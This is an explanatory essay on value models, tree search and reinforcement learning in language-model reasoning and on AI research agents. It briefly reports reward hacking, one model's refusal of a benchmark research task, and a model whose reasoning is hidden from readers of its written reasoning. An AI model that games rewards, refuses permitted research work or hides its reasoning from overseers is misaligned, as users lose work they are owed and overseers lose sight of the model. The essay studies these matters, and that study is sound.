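| AlphaDev | Sort a few numbers | A list of processor instructions | Correctness, and length or speed |
| AlphaEvolve | The user's choice | A program with parts marked for change | The user's function |

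People also knew that better algorithms would matter, because matrix multiplication is used throughout computing and programs sort short lists trillions of times a day. Nothing in AlphaTensor's game reflects this importance, since saving one multiplication earns one point whether or not anyone uses the algorithm.

Each choice limited what the search could find. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed set of coefficients may exclude good algorithms. The size of the matrices was a stricter limit. To reach an exponent of 9/4, a method for 3×3 matrices could use at most 11 multiplications, since 3^(9/4) ≈ 11.8. Kauers and Moosbauer cite a proof that 3×3 matrices need at least 19, so AlphaTensor could not have found OpenAI's result in its 3×3 game, however well it played.

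Setting up the game can take longer than playing it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only once they saw early results. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to code for computing on encrypted data, a programmer likewise begins by writing the instructions, the first program and the evaluator.

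Setting up the game took some research intuition, but a machine could do or learn parts of this work. The tensor encoding was decades old, so DeepMind's team could take it from the literature, and a language model could do the same. Designing a score gives fairly quick feedback, because a bad score soon produces useless winning algorithms. An agent could therefore practise designing scores, much as it could practise choosing small experiments.

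OpenAI's result suggests that some of this work is already unnecessary. According to 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company gave an internal model about 4,000 research questions to test its abilities. The selected results fill 730 manuscripts and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro-level computing each. The model had to find its own way of representing each problem.

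But the questions still came from outside the model, and they were open problems that mathematicians already thought worth asking. The model's success shows that it can find promising approaches to such problems. It is much weaker evidence that the model could have written a good list of 4,000 questions, or picked out from 730 manuscripts the few answers that will change how mathematicians work.

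## Value models and tree search in language-model reasoning

People had to turn matrix multiplication into a game before AlphaTensor could work on it. A language model that solves a problem in writing is already close to playing a game, because it builds its answer piece by piece and a computer can often check the result. Researchers have therefore tried to give language models a value estimate and a tree search, as AlphaGo had.

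### A chain of reasoning as a game

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to apply game terms to language-model reasoning. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. A move adds a token (a word or part of one) or a longer step. The reward is zero until the end, then 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Adding text to text is deterministic, so a program can construct the next state without error, as in Go. The only exception is when the model uses a tool, such as a web search, whose reply comes from outside. In the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), the language model is the policy, and a value model scores its unfinished solutions.

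The value of an unfinished solution is the probability that this model will complete it correctly. To estimate it, a program can let the model finish the text several times and count the correct answers. Suppose the question asks for the largest solution of *x*⁴ − 5*x*² + 4 = 0, which is 2. The counts below are invented:

| Latest step | Correct completions | Value | Is the step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
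| None, question only | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | – |
| "Let *y* = *x*², so *y*² − 5*y* + 4 = 0" | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Yes |
| "Note that *x* = 0 is not a solution" | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Yes |
| "So *y* = 1 or *y* = −4" | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | No |

The substitution helps, the remark about zero has no effect, and the sign error nearly ruins the solution, although the model catches it in one of the eight completions. Eight completions per step give only a rough estimate, and the first rise, of 0.25, has a standard error of about 0.21. Labelling a 50-step solution this way would take 400 completions, so developers train a value model to predict the result from the text alone.

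Such a value model needs information about the model whose work it judges. Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict how often a much weaker model with 8 billion parameters would complete its solutions correctly. GPT-5's average squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when it was told the weaker model's size and usual success rate. An 8-billion-parameter value model trained on real results had an error of 0.051. *TPPO* (2026) points out that the correct estimate also changes during training, because training changes the model whose success it predicts.

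### Grading the steps

A *process reward model* grades each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. Its training labels come from people who mark the steps or from completions like those in the table. A model trained on completions is close to a value model, but developers usually use it differently, by adding its grades to the reward.

This allows reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce text that scores well without being better. If every correct step earned a point, the model could pad its solution with remarks like the one about zero. A value model gives no credit for that remark because the remark doesn't change the chance of success.

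### From Tree of Thoughts to rStar-Math

*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) was an early attempt to use search in language-model reasoning. It treated partial solutions as nodes of a tree that a program could explore, rather than committing to a single line of reasoning. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* followed game-playing AI more closely, using search both to produce answers and to train the model.

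*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes the best-known success of this approach, rStar-Math, from January 2025. A small language model proposed steps that each combined an explanation with Python code, and running the code filtered out some of the mistakes. Monte Carlo tree search assembled the steps into solutions, which then trained the language model and a process reward model that guided the next search. This is expert iteration with a language model as the apprentice. After four rounds on 747,000 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 90.0% of MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and 53.3% of the problems in AIME, a harder American school competition. It outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading reasoning model of the time.

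### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without both

In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reached strong results with neither tree search nor process rewards. During training, its first model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question and received rewards only for correct answers and for following a simple format. Its success rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero started from a far larger model than rStar-Math did, so the two results don't show which method is better. R1-Zero's result does show that this level of performance didn't require search.

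DeepSeek's team tried process rewards and tree search early on but abandoned both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, gives the reasons. Process rewards failed because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model to judge the steps invites reward hacking and requires repeated retraining. Tree search faced an enormous number of possible continuations, and the team could not train a value model precise enough to guide it. Without accurate value estimates, the search did not produce the steady improvement it had in AlphaGo Zero.

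DeepSeek also left out the learned value estimate that most training of this kind had used. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the earlier standard method, a second network called the critic estimates the value of the text at every token. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. If answer *i* receives reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

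*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the other answers less likely. With five correct answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. As in *R-Zero*, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong provides no training signal.

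The group's mean is 0.625, the same as in the first row of the table. GRPO therefore does estimate a value, but only for the question, before the model has written anything. Every token in an answer shares one advantage. If a wrong answer contains the substitution and then the sign error, GRPO discourages both equally. With an accurate critic, training would instead encourage the substitution, which raised the value by 0.25, and discourage the sign error, which lowered it by 0.75.

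Developers accepted this loss because critics needed a lot of memory and were unreliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes of memory, and a separate critic of the same size doubles that. Early in training, the critic's predictions are also noisy enough to disrupt the model's learning.

### Why critics misjudge unfinished reasoning

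Part of the trouble also affected AlphaGo's failed first value network. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) points out that standard critic training labels every state of a response with the same final outcome. A 10,000-token solution therefore supplies 10,000 examples but only one result, and the labels don't show where the solution went wrong.

*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested critics on household tasks in a text-based world and on simulated online shopping. The critics predicted the result less accurately the further a decision was from the end of the task. For the most distant decisions, they could still predict something about how the task would end, but they ranked alternative actions hardly better than chance.

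Shan and colleagues suspect that the deeper cause is the ordinary critic's single pass through the network, which allows only a limited number of sequential computing steps. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose values probably cannot be calculated that way, however large the network. This doesn't prove that mathematical reasoning is such a problem, but the team's experiments fit the idea, since critics with 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters made errors of about the same size.

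The team then trained a critic that reasons in writing before it gives a score from 0 to 10. Both kinds of critic had to pick the best of several possible next steps:

| Candidates | Random guess | One-pass critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 13% | 20% | 33% |

The reasoning critic's advantage grew on unfamiliar material. After training only on mathematics, it had a squared error of 0.030 on science questions, compared with 0.058 for the one-pass critic. The effect was smaller on the language model being trained, which averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests with the reasoning critic, 50.4% with the one-pass critic and 50.2% with GRPO. Each round of training with the reasoning critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO.

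These results complicate the idea of research intuition as a value network. In Go, a network can judge a position well in a single pass. If a network needs to write out its reasoning to tell which of two steps in a mathematics problem is better, and is then right 71% of the time, a quick judgment of a half-finished research project may be unreliable. A slower judgment could still be useful, since several minutes of reasoning take far less time than a month of experiments.

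### Value models for long tasks

GRPO needs several complete attempts at each task, which is manageable for a school mathematics problem but burdensome when an agent works for hours in a software project. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and found that the better method depends on how many attempts each training update can use.

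Their explanation concerns the direction in which an update moves the model. A critic reduces the noise in that direction, but its mistakes also bend it away from the best one. With *B* attempts per update, the expected agreement with the best direction is approximately

*c* / √(1 + *ν*/*B*)

where *c* is the agreement that remains once the noise has averaged out, and *ν* measures the noise. Perfect agreement is 1. Take an invented critic with *c* = 0.8 and *ν* = 100, and a group comparison with *c* = 1 and *ν* = 1,000:

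| Attempts per update | With the critic | With group comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

More attempts reduce the noise in group comparison but not the critic's bias, so group comparison eventually outperforms the critic. Longer tasks require more attempts to reach that point. In a simulated running task, the noise of group comparison rose from 144 to 4,032 as the number of actions increased from 5 to 200.

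The results with language models matched this account's predictions. On mathematics problems, PPO led by about two points with 4 or 16 attempts per update, but by 1,024 attempts GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. With agents on computer-terminal tasks of up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts, and GRPO caught up only at 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 processor-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts, however, GRPO needed 18–29% less computing than PPO for the same result.

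*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to its limit, using one attempt per task. Training on a group of attempts has to wait for the slowest one, by which time the model has changed, and in some environments the same situation never recurs. A single attempt can't be compared with others, so the method depends entirely on the value model. The team trained the value model on a large amount of data beforehand and updated it twice for every policy update. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 29.8% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, compared with 27.0% after GRPO and 23.0% before either. On a set of mathematical olympiad problems it scored 74.0%, compared with 70.0%. The method was then used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

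Training the value model beforehand seems to matter a great deal. *Li²SAO* (2026) reports a reproduction without the pretrained value model, which is not public. The reproduction still beat GRPO on agent tasks but lost to it on reasoning problems, and it lagged far behind early in training. *T1* (2026) likewise trained the critic for its terminal agent on the full set of tasks once before using it to update the agent.

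A critic can also use information that the agent lacks. Wei and colleagues gave their critic the reference solution or the hidden tests, much as AlphaStar's value network was given the opponent's units during training. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives this extra information as one reason to keep a critic when training agents on long coding tasks. Another reason is that a critic makes it possible to penalize one faulty tool call without penalizing the whole session.

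Research favors a value model because attempts are long, expensive and few, and a laboratory can't run the same project eight times from the same starting point and compare the results. But value models are also hardest to train under these conditions. Hou and colleagues could train theirs on many finished attempts at tasks with automatic checks. A laboratory would also most want a forecast at the start of a project, and the critics' early predictions in *From Outcomes to Steps* were close to chance.

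### Why visit counts mean little in language

A better value model would remove one obstacle to tree search, but the other, the set of possible moves, would remain. Jang points out that AlphaGo's formula for selecting moves relies on visit counts. In Go, the search returns to a good move hundreds of times, but a language model will most likely never sample the same step twice. If a step has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the chance of sampling that step again is 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250. Nearly every branch then has a count of one, so the formula can't distinguish neglected ideas from exhausted ones. Jang also suspects that the formula would be too greedy, favoring steps that are obviously correct but don't help solve the problem.

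*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real search. Branch A, which the search had already visited eight times, solved a problem by substitution. Branch B used the same method in different wording, and branch C used a different identity. B and C had one visit each, so the standard formula treated them as equally new.

Their remedy estimates how often similar reasoning has occurred in the search. Each time a piece of reasoning occurs, the program attaches a random string of +1s and −1s to it, and a small network learns to predict the string from the language model's internal activity. After *n* similar occurrences, the best prediction for each position in the string is the average of *n* random signs, and the expected square of that average is 1/*n*. A squared prediction near ¼ therefore suggests that this kind of step has occurred about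 four times, even if the wording varied.

For a model with 4 billion parameters, the average scores on five mathematics competitions were:

| Training method | Answering directly | With ordinary tree search | With learned counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group comparison | 52.0% | 59.7% | – |
| Ordinary tree search | 53.3% | 62.1% | – |
| Tree search with learned counts | 54.0% | 63.8% | 66.5% |

Search while answering added roughly 8 to 12 points, but training on the search results improved the model's direct answers by only one or two. AlphaGo Zero's strength came from this kind of training. The larger gain from search may come partly from majority voting, because the search rewarded branches whose answers agreed with the majority. R1-Zero gained almost nine points on AIME just by taking the most common of several answers, without a tree.

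Search during training can still save computation. *DeepSearch* (2025) reports an average of 62.95% on mathematics tests, a record at the time for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 5.7 times fewer processor-hours than longer training without search. But Zhang and colleagues list it among several studies in which tree search did only modestly better than group comparison.

How much harm a value model's errors do depends on what the estimate is used for:

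| Use of the estimate | Effect of an error |
|---|---|
| Subtracted from the final result, as a baseline | More noise, but the same goal |
| Replaces part of the final result | A bias that more attempts don't remove |
| Chooses which branch to extend | The search prefers overrated branches |
| Serves as the reward | Training produces overrated text |

Shan and colleagues rely on the first row when they argue that value models resist reward hacking better than process reward models do. If a critic overrates an unfinished solution, a correct answer still receives more reward than a wrong one. The same model would be much less safe for guiding search. For a laboratory, this suggests using a learned judge of research to help assign credit in finished projects well before using it to choose new ones.

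### Search inside a single text

Patel asked Jang whether language models already learn something like tree search on their own, since they can try an approach and go back if it isn't working. Jang agreed that they produce something that looks like human reasoning without an explicit tree.

During training, R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer, and it began to check its results and try alternatives, though nobody had programmed it to reconsider its work. In one solution, it squared an equation twice, got a fourth-degree polynomial, then wrote "Wait, wait" and started again from the original equation. Its use of "wait" rose sharply around the same stage of training.

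Here backtracking is a move like any other, and the model learns when to make it. This avoids the problem of visit counts and lets a later attempt use everything the model wrote in an earlier one, whereas AlphaGo's search passes only numbers between branches. To abandon an approach at the right moment, the model must somehow judge it unpromising, so it may have learned a value estimate without a separate value network.

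This kind of search lacks AlphaGo Zero's separate target for every move. If an answer is correct, GRPO reinforces the dead ends along with the step that solved the problem. Jang thinks looking ahead along several lines could return in another form, particularly in mathematics, where good paths are easier to recognize than in, for example, a business negotiation.

### What is known about the leading models of late 2026

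The clearest public evidence of value models in large-scale training comes from the published descriptions of how GLM-5.2 and KAT-Coder-V2.5 were trained. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about how they train their best models, and they have not confirmed whether those models use explicit tree search or a learned value estimate.

According to *GPT-6 Astra Review*, a blog post on the model that OpenAI released in September 2026, the model uses a technique the company calls recurrent depth. The model passes the same query through its network repeatedly and does part of its reasoning in internal activity instead of text, so a reader of its written reasoning can no longer see every approach it considered and dropped. This description mentions neither a tree nor a value model.

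## Research agents that search over experiments

A tree search over reasoning steps has to estimate how good each step is, but an agent that searches over experiments can measure this because each node of its tree is an experiment it has already run. Each node holds a hypothesis, the code that tests it, the logs and a score, such as the trained model's accuracy on validation data. To extend the tree, the agent picks a node, changes its code and runs the new version.

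The systems differ mainly in how they pick the node. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compare six of them, including these:

- Autoresearch keeps a single program and accepts a change only if the score improves.
- AIDE alternates between improving the best node and repairing nodes whose code failed.
- The AI Scientist, an early attempt to automate research from the idea to the finished paper, at first pursued each idea on a list separately and learned nothing from one for the next. Its second version searches a tree, best nodes first, while a language model keeps a journal to guide it.
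- AIRA uses Monte Carlo tree search.

AIRA's selection rule is an older relative of AlphaGo's. In its standard form, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

average score + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of experiments in that branch and *N* the number in all branches together. Suppose one branch averages 0.8 after four experiments and another scored 0.6 in its only one. With *c* = 0.5 the rule gives 1.12 and 1.23, so the search returns to the neglected branch, whereas AIDE would go on improving its best program.

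These agents have only the scores of finished programs to guide their search. They lack a value network like AlphaGo's, and a program's score doesn't measure how much better its successors could become.

### Whether the search strategy matters

Zou and colleagues gave all six agents the same language model and code editor. Each agent ran 100 experiments on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, three times over. On the scale below, 1 is the full distance from the worst possible result to the best.

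| Agent | How it searches | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | Best-first tree with a journal | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | One program, improvements only | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Best node or failed node | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolving population, as in AlphaEvolve | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist, version 1 | Separate ideas | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

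The simplest agent nearly tied with the most elaborate one, and the agent whose search was closest to AlphaGo's ranked last. The small number of trials is probably part of the reason. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for a single move, while these agents had 100 experiments for a whole project, so each branch had few results to average.

The averages don't show how much results varied between tasks. On one image-recognition task, Autoresearch improved the score by 0.003 and the second AI Scientist improved it by 0.113. On a privacy task, Autoresearch led by 0.575 to 0.482. Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well where many small changes help and gets stuck where few do. They built an agent that starts greedily and branches out once progress stops, and it averaged 0.208. But they tested it on the same 18 tasks they had drawn the idea from, so the result only weakly supports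 the idea.

### Telling a bad idea from a bad implementation

In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026) object that a node's score mixes the quality of an idea with the quality of its implementation. In their example, an agent working with sequence data gets a better score from an LSTM, an older network that reads its input one step at a time, than from an untuned transformer. A search guided by scores will keep refining the LSTM, although the transformer might overtake it after tuning.

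Suppose the LSTM scores 0.70 and could reach 0.72, while the transformer scores 0.60 and could reach 0.85. A value function would rank them by the scores they could reach, so it would put the transformer first.

Their system, ARTS, leaves the choice to a reasoning model called the scientist. A different model, the executor, writes the code:

1. Before any experiment, the scientist studies the data, the starting code and the scoring method.
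2. It reads an outline of the tree and can open any node to see its code, training curves and error messages.
3. It picks a node to build on and lists several hypotheses, each with a probability.
4. A separate program draws one of them at random, because the scientist tends to take the first on its own list.
5. The executor implements that hypothesis and runs it, and the scientist adds a short lesson to its notes.

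ARTS and AIRA responded differently to early setbacks on a task of classifying recordings of brain activity. ARTS began with a standard image network applied to pictures of the signals and got an error of 0.557. Its next two experiments, which tried a different network and a way of varying the training data, did worse, with errors of 0.702 and 0.565. At a similar point, AIRA switched from image networks to handcrafted features, and its follow-up experiments with those had errors of 4.08 and 9.43. ARTS read the logs of its two failed experiments and found that the error was still falling when training stopped. It concluded that the networks needed longer training, kept the approach and eventually reached an error of 0.467.

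With OpenAI's o3 as the scientist, ARTS had the best result on 16 of 22 tasks. Its average score was 15.3% above that of the strongest rival method when each had eight hours per run. Another result supports the original objection more directly. When Juneja and colleagues changed only the executor on a language-modelling task, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.72. Judging the scientist's ideas by score would therefore have led to opposite conclusions, depending on the executor.

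Juneja and colleagues also credit variety. In a sample they labelled by hand, 45% of ARTS's experiments opened a new direction, compared with 3% of AIRA's. But Zou and colleagues found no relation between the variety of an agent's programs and its final result. Trying many directions may help only if the agent can also tell which failures to ignore.

A long search produces more logs than a model can read at once. The trained version, ARTS*, therefore trains the scientist on its own search tree during the search. The scientist proposes a group of experiments and the executor runs them all. An experiment gets a reward of −0.5 if it produces no valid result, −0.2 if it does worse than the starting program, 1 if its score is in the top 30% so far, and 0 otherwise. As in *Ranked Reward*, the score needed for a reward of 1 rises as the agent improves.

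On 12 tasks, this training raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter research agent from 0.72 to 1.01, where 1 equals the best human result. The agent matched or beat o3 on about half of these tasks, at as little as a fifth of the inference cost. In a maze task, it returned to a network with memory, which other methods had dropped because early versions trained unstably. Its score on that task slightly exceeded the best human result.

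One extreme result can inflate the averages, because scores above the human best are not capped. On the task of predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic, the trained model reached 99.8% accuracy against a human best of 83.0%, which counts as a score of 3.6. That looks more like leaked answers than a better idea. Without this task, training still raises the average from about 0.52 to 0.77.

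ARTS* also does not learn a value function. Its reward depends only on the score of the next experiment, and rewarding longer sequences worked less well. The scientist learns which idea will do well on its next attempt, so an idea that needs five attempts would still receive no reward for the first four.

### Choosing among experiments before running them

ARTS has to run a hypothesis to learn how it scores. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge that compares candidates before they are run. The paper starts from a form of the research agent AIRA-dojo that always builds on its best program so far and writes one new version at a time. With the judge, the agent writes 15 versions instead. The judge, a language model, reads their code and the scores of earlier experiments, then compares the versions in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The agent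 runs only the winner. The judge compares versions rather than predicting their scores because language models had proved unreliable at such predictions.

In a second variant, the judge can first run pilot experiments for up to five minutes, for instance with less data or shorter training. The table shows averages over 20 tasks. Each run had 24 hours on one processor, and a score of 1 equals the best published result.

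| How the agent chooses among candidates | Final score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| Judge that only reads | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Judge with pilot experiments | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Runs all and keeps the best, extra runs not counted | 0.748 | – |

The last row shows the upper limit for this kind of choice. The reading judge achieved 42% of the possible gain, and the judge with pilots achieved 70%. But the effect is not firmly established. A run with either judge beat a run without one about 59% of the time, and the 95% confidence intervals start barely above 50%.

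Foster and colleagues also tested judges on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier searches. The judge had to say which program in each pair had led to the better descendant, which is close to estimating each program's value. Leading language models that only read the programs were right 65–67% of the time. Five-minute pilots raised accuracy to 79%, and four-hour pilots raised it to 84%.

These labels come from searches that favored programs with good early scores, which gave those programs more chances to produce a good descendant. If one of those searches had dropped the untuned transformer, the transformer would appear in the data as a poor idea, and a judge trained on the data would learn to drop it too. Foster and colleagues used an existing model as their judge without training it, so their gains come from that model's general judgment. It remains open whether a judge could learn from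 the results of its own choices.

### Models against human experts

*TasteVal* compares models with people, whereas all these comparisons are between programs. The model under test, the Researcher, describes each experiment in words, and a Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements it. The Researcher sees validation scores but never the final test score. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100 processor and 120 hours overall, and experiments run one at a time.

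The human experts worked with the same Coder under the same limits. Each had 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the subject beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. Relying on the Coder doesn't seem to have hurt the models' performance, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it wrote its own code.

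The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which compares how many hours two attempts take to reach the weaker one's final score. If the expert finishes after 40 hours and the model passes the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes after 40 hours with a score the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = ¼.

Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 is an average over seven tasks, because the model refused the eighth. The interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), mostly because there are few tasks and their multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before.

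The models' final scores relative to the experts', regardless of the computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Diminishing returns could explain why final scores have grown more slowly than efficiency. Suppose the expert scores 1 and each doubling of computing adds 0.1 to a model's score. If a model that matches the expert in 40 hours becomes four times as efficient, it needs only 10 hours to match the expert, but it scores only 1.2 if it uses all 40. A laboratory that wants a better result than anyone has achieved should therefore pay more attention to the trend in final scores.

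The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Jaffe and Sherburn sampled 540 final submissions by models and found none with a component new to the literature, but the experts' submissions contained none either.

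Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as efficient when it had to reason for at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, but the effect is uncertain because the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1.

Jaffe and Sherburn stress that they designed the tasks to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the validation data resembles the test data. A natural objection is that the benchmark therefore measures how well a model optimizes a given metric, and Jaffe and Sherburn largely concede this. They attribute progress so far to "shallow and moderate optimization", a description they take from Manish Shetty of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

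To test how much the metric mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, so the models had to invent their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had known the metric.

Choosing experiments well is only part of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from another test, InnovationEval.

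### Choosing the question

*TasteVal* always supplies the problem. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, point out that its results come from "the much cleaner field of AI R&D" and test models in a messier one. Their SnyderBench asked 19 models to come up with questions about cause and effect in American politics and propose studies to answer them. Doctoral candidates and language models compared each proposal with a condensed paper by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and, separately, which answer would teach more.

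The graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost all the leading models released since January 2026 to Snyder's. These newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule affects some people and not others. The graders still found most models' questions less valuable than Snyder's.

This may not show a lack of taste, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question in political science might not be a meaningful target. Also, Snyder had carried out the published studies, but no one has carried out the model-written designs, which may look convincing on paper and fail once someone collects the data.

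*IdeaTaste* seems to show the opposite, since its agents found the research community's directions more easily than the community's concrete approaches. The models probably explain part of the difference, because most of those in *IdeaTaste* were small or built for speed, while SnyderBench included Fable 5.2. The tasks also differ. A political scientist can choose from a fairly short list of known designs, and graders can accept any that fits, whereas an approach in *IdeaTaste* counts only if it resembles one in a paper published in 2026.

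Matching human ideas is a doubtful measure of a proposal's quality. In the benchmark's own data, Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers who did not know the source gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less accurately than a weaker program did.

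The reviewers scored the models' proposals almost as high as the papers for presentation, 58 against 63, but much lower for expected success, 50 against 71. Proposals that resembled no published paper did worst, at 47. *IdeaTaste* concludes that these were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. That is the most likely explanation, although reviewers would also give a low score to a strange idea that happened to be right.

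Judging proposals is harder to test than writing them, because someone has to supply the right answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to rate proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. On first reading, pairs of researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After discussions in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about.

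Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs with a clear difference in ratings, on which other researchers would agree about 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, and the others were close to chance. The standard error is about 5 percentage points. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly, so it showed no sign of a reliable first impression.

The models failed partly because they favored whichever proposal best answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

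The disagreement among the researchers matters more for learning intuition, because a network trained on their first impressions would have learned mostly noise. Scientific Judge avoided this problem by learning from citations, but those exist only for finished papers.

### Which of Go's conditions these studies supply

None of this work has known rules in the sense that Go does. A program can work out exactly what code an edit will produce, but not what result the code will have. None has an opponent that improves with the agent either. The studies differ in how costly a trial is and in what decides the outcome:

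| Work | One trial | What decides the outcome | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Up to 40 minutes | A fixed metric | Projects with more than 100 experiments |
| Juneja and colleagues | Part of an eight-hour run | A fixed metric | Ideas that need many attempts to pay off |
| Foster and colleagues | Part of a 24-hour run, with five-minute pilots | A fixed metric | A judge trained on its own results |
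| Jaffe and Sherburn | Part of a 40-hour computing budget | A fixed metric | Choice of the problem |
| Hall and Myers | No experiment | Graders' preferences | Whether the studies would work |
| *IdeaTaste* | No experiment | Later papers and reviewers | Whether unusual proposals would succeed |
| Baig and colleagues | No experiment | Researchers' preferences | Whether the preferred proposals lead to better research |

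The first four rows have clear outcomes because people had chosen the problem and the metric. When a model has to choose the question or judge someone else's, there is no such outcome, so its choice or judgment is evaluated against opinions or later publications.

### Go as the final check

The agents that helped Jang rebuild a Go program in the spring of 2026 rarely reconsidered an unpromising line of work. Jaffe and Sherburn saw an extreme form of this in older models such as o1, which typically kept adjusting the settings of their first working solution.

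Jang's proposal to train research skill on the same task, with games as the final check, would give an agent a clear outcome. It could also provide the opponent that research usually lacks. If two research agents built Go programs with the same computing budget and the programs played a match, the better researcher would usually win, and each agent would face a stronger opponent as the other improved.

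The trials would still be expensive. A project that uses 40 hours of computing, as in *TasteVal*, costs $100 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games in three days, and the same number of research projects would cost $490 million. Smaller projects would cost less, and an agent that predicts the result of every experiment gets more feedback from a project than the final result alone provides.

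Such training could also produce an agent that is good only at building Go programs. A laboratory could test for this by measuring the agent's compute multiplier on unrelated tasks before and after the training. A clear gain would be the first solid evidence for the transfer that Jang expects and Patel doubts. That evidence would apply to choosing experiments but not to choosing research problems, since a Go program's developer never has to decide whether Go is the right problem.
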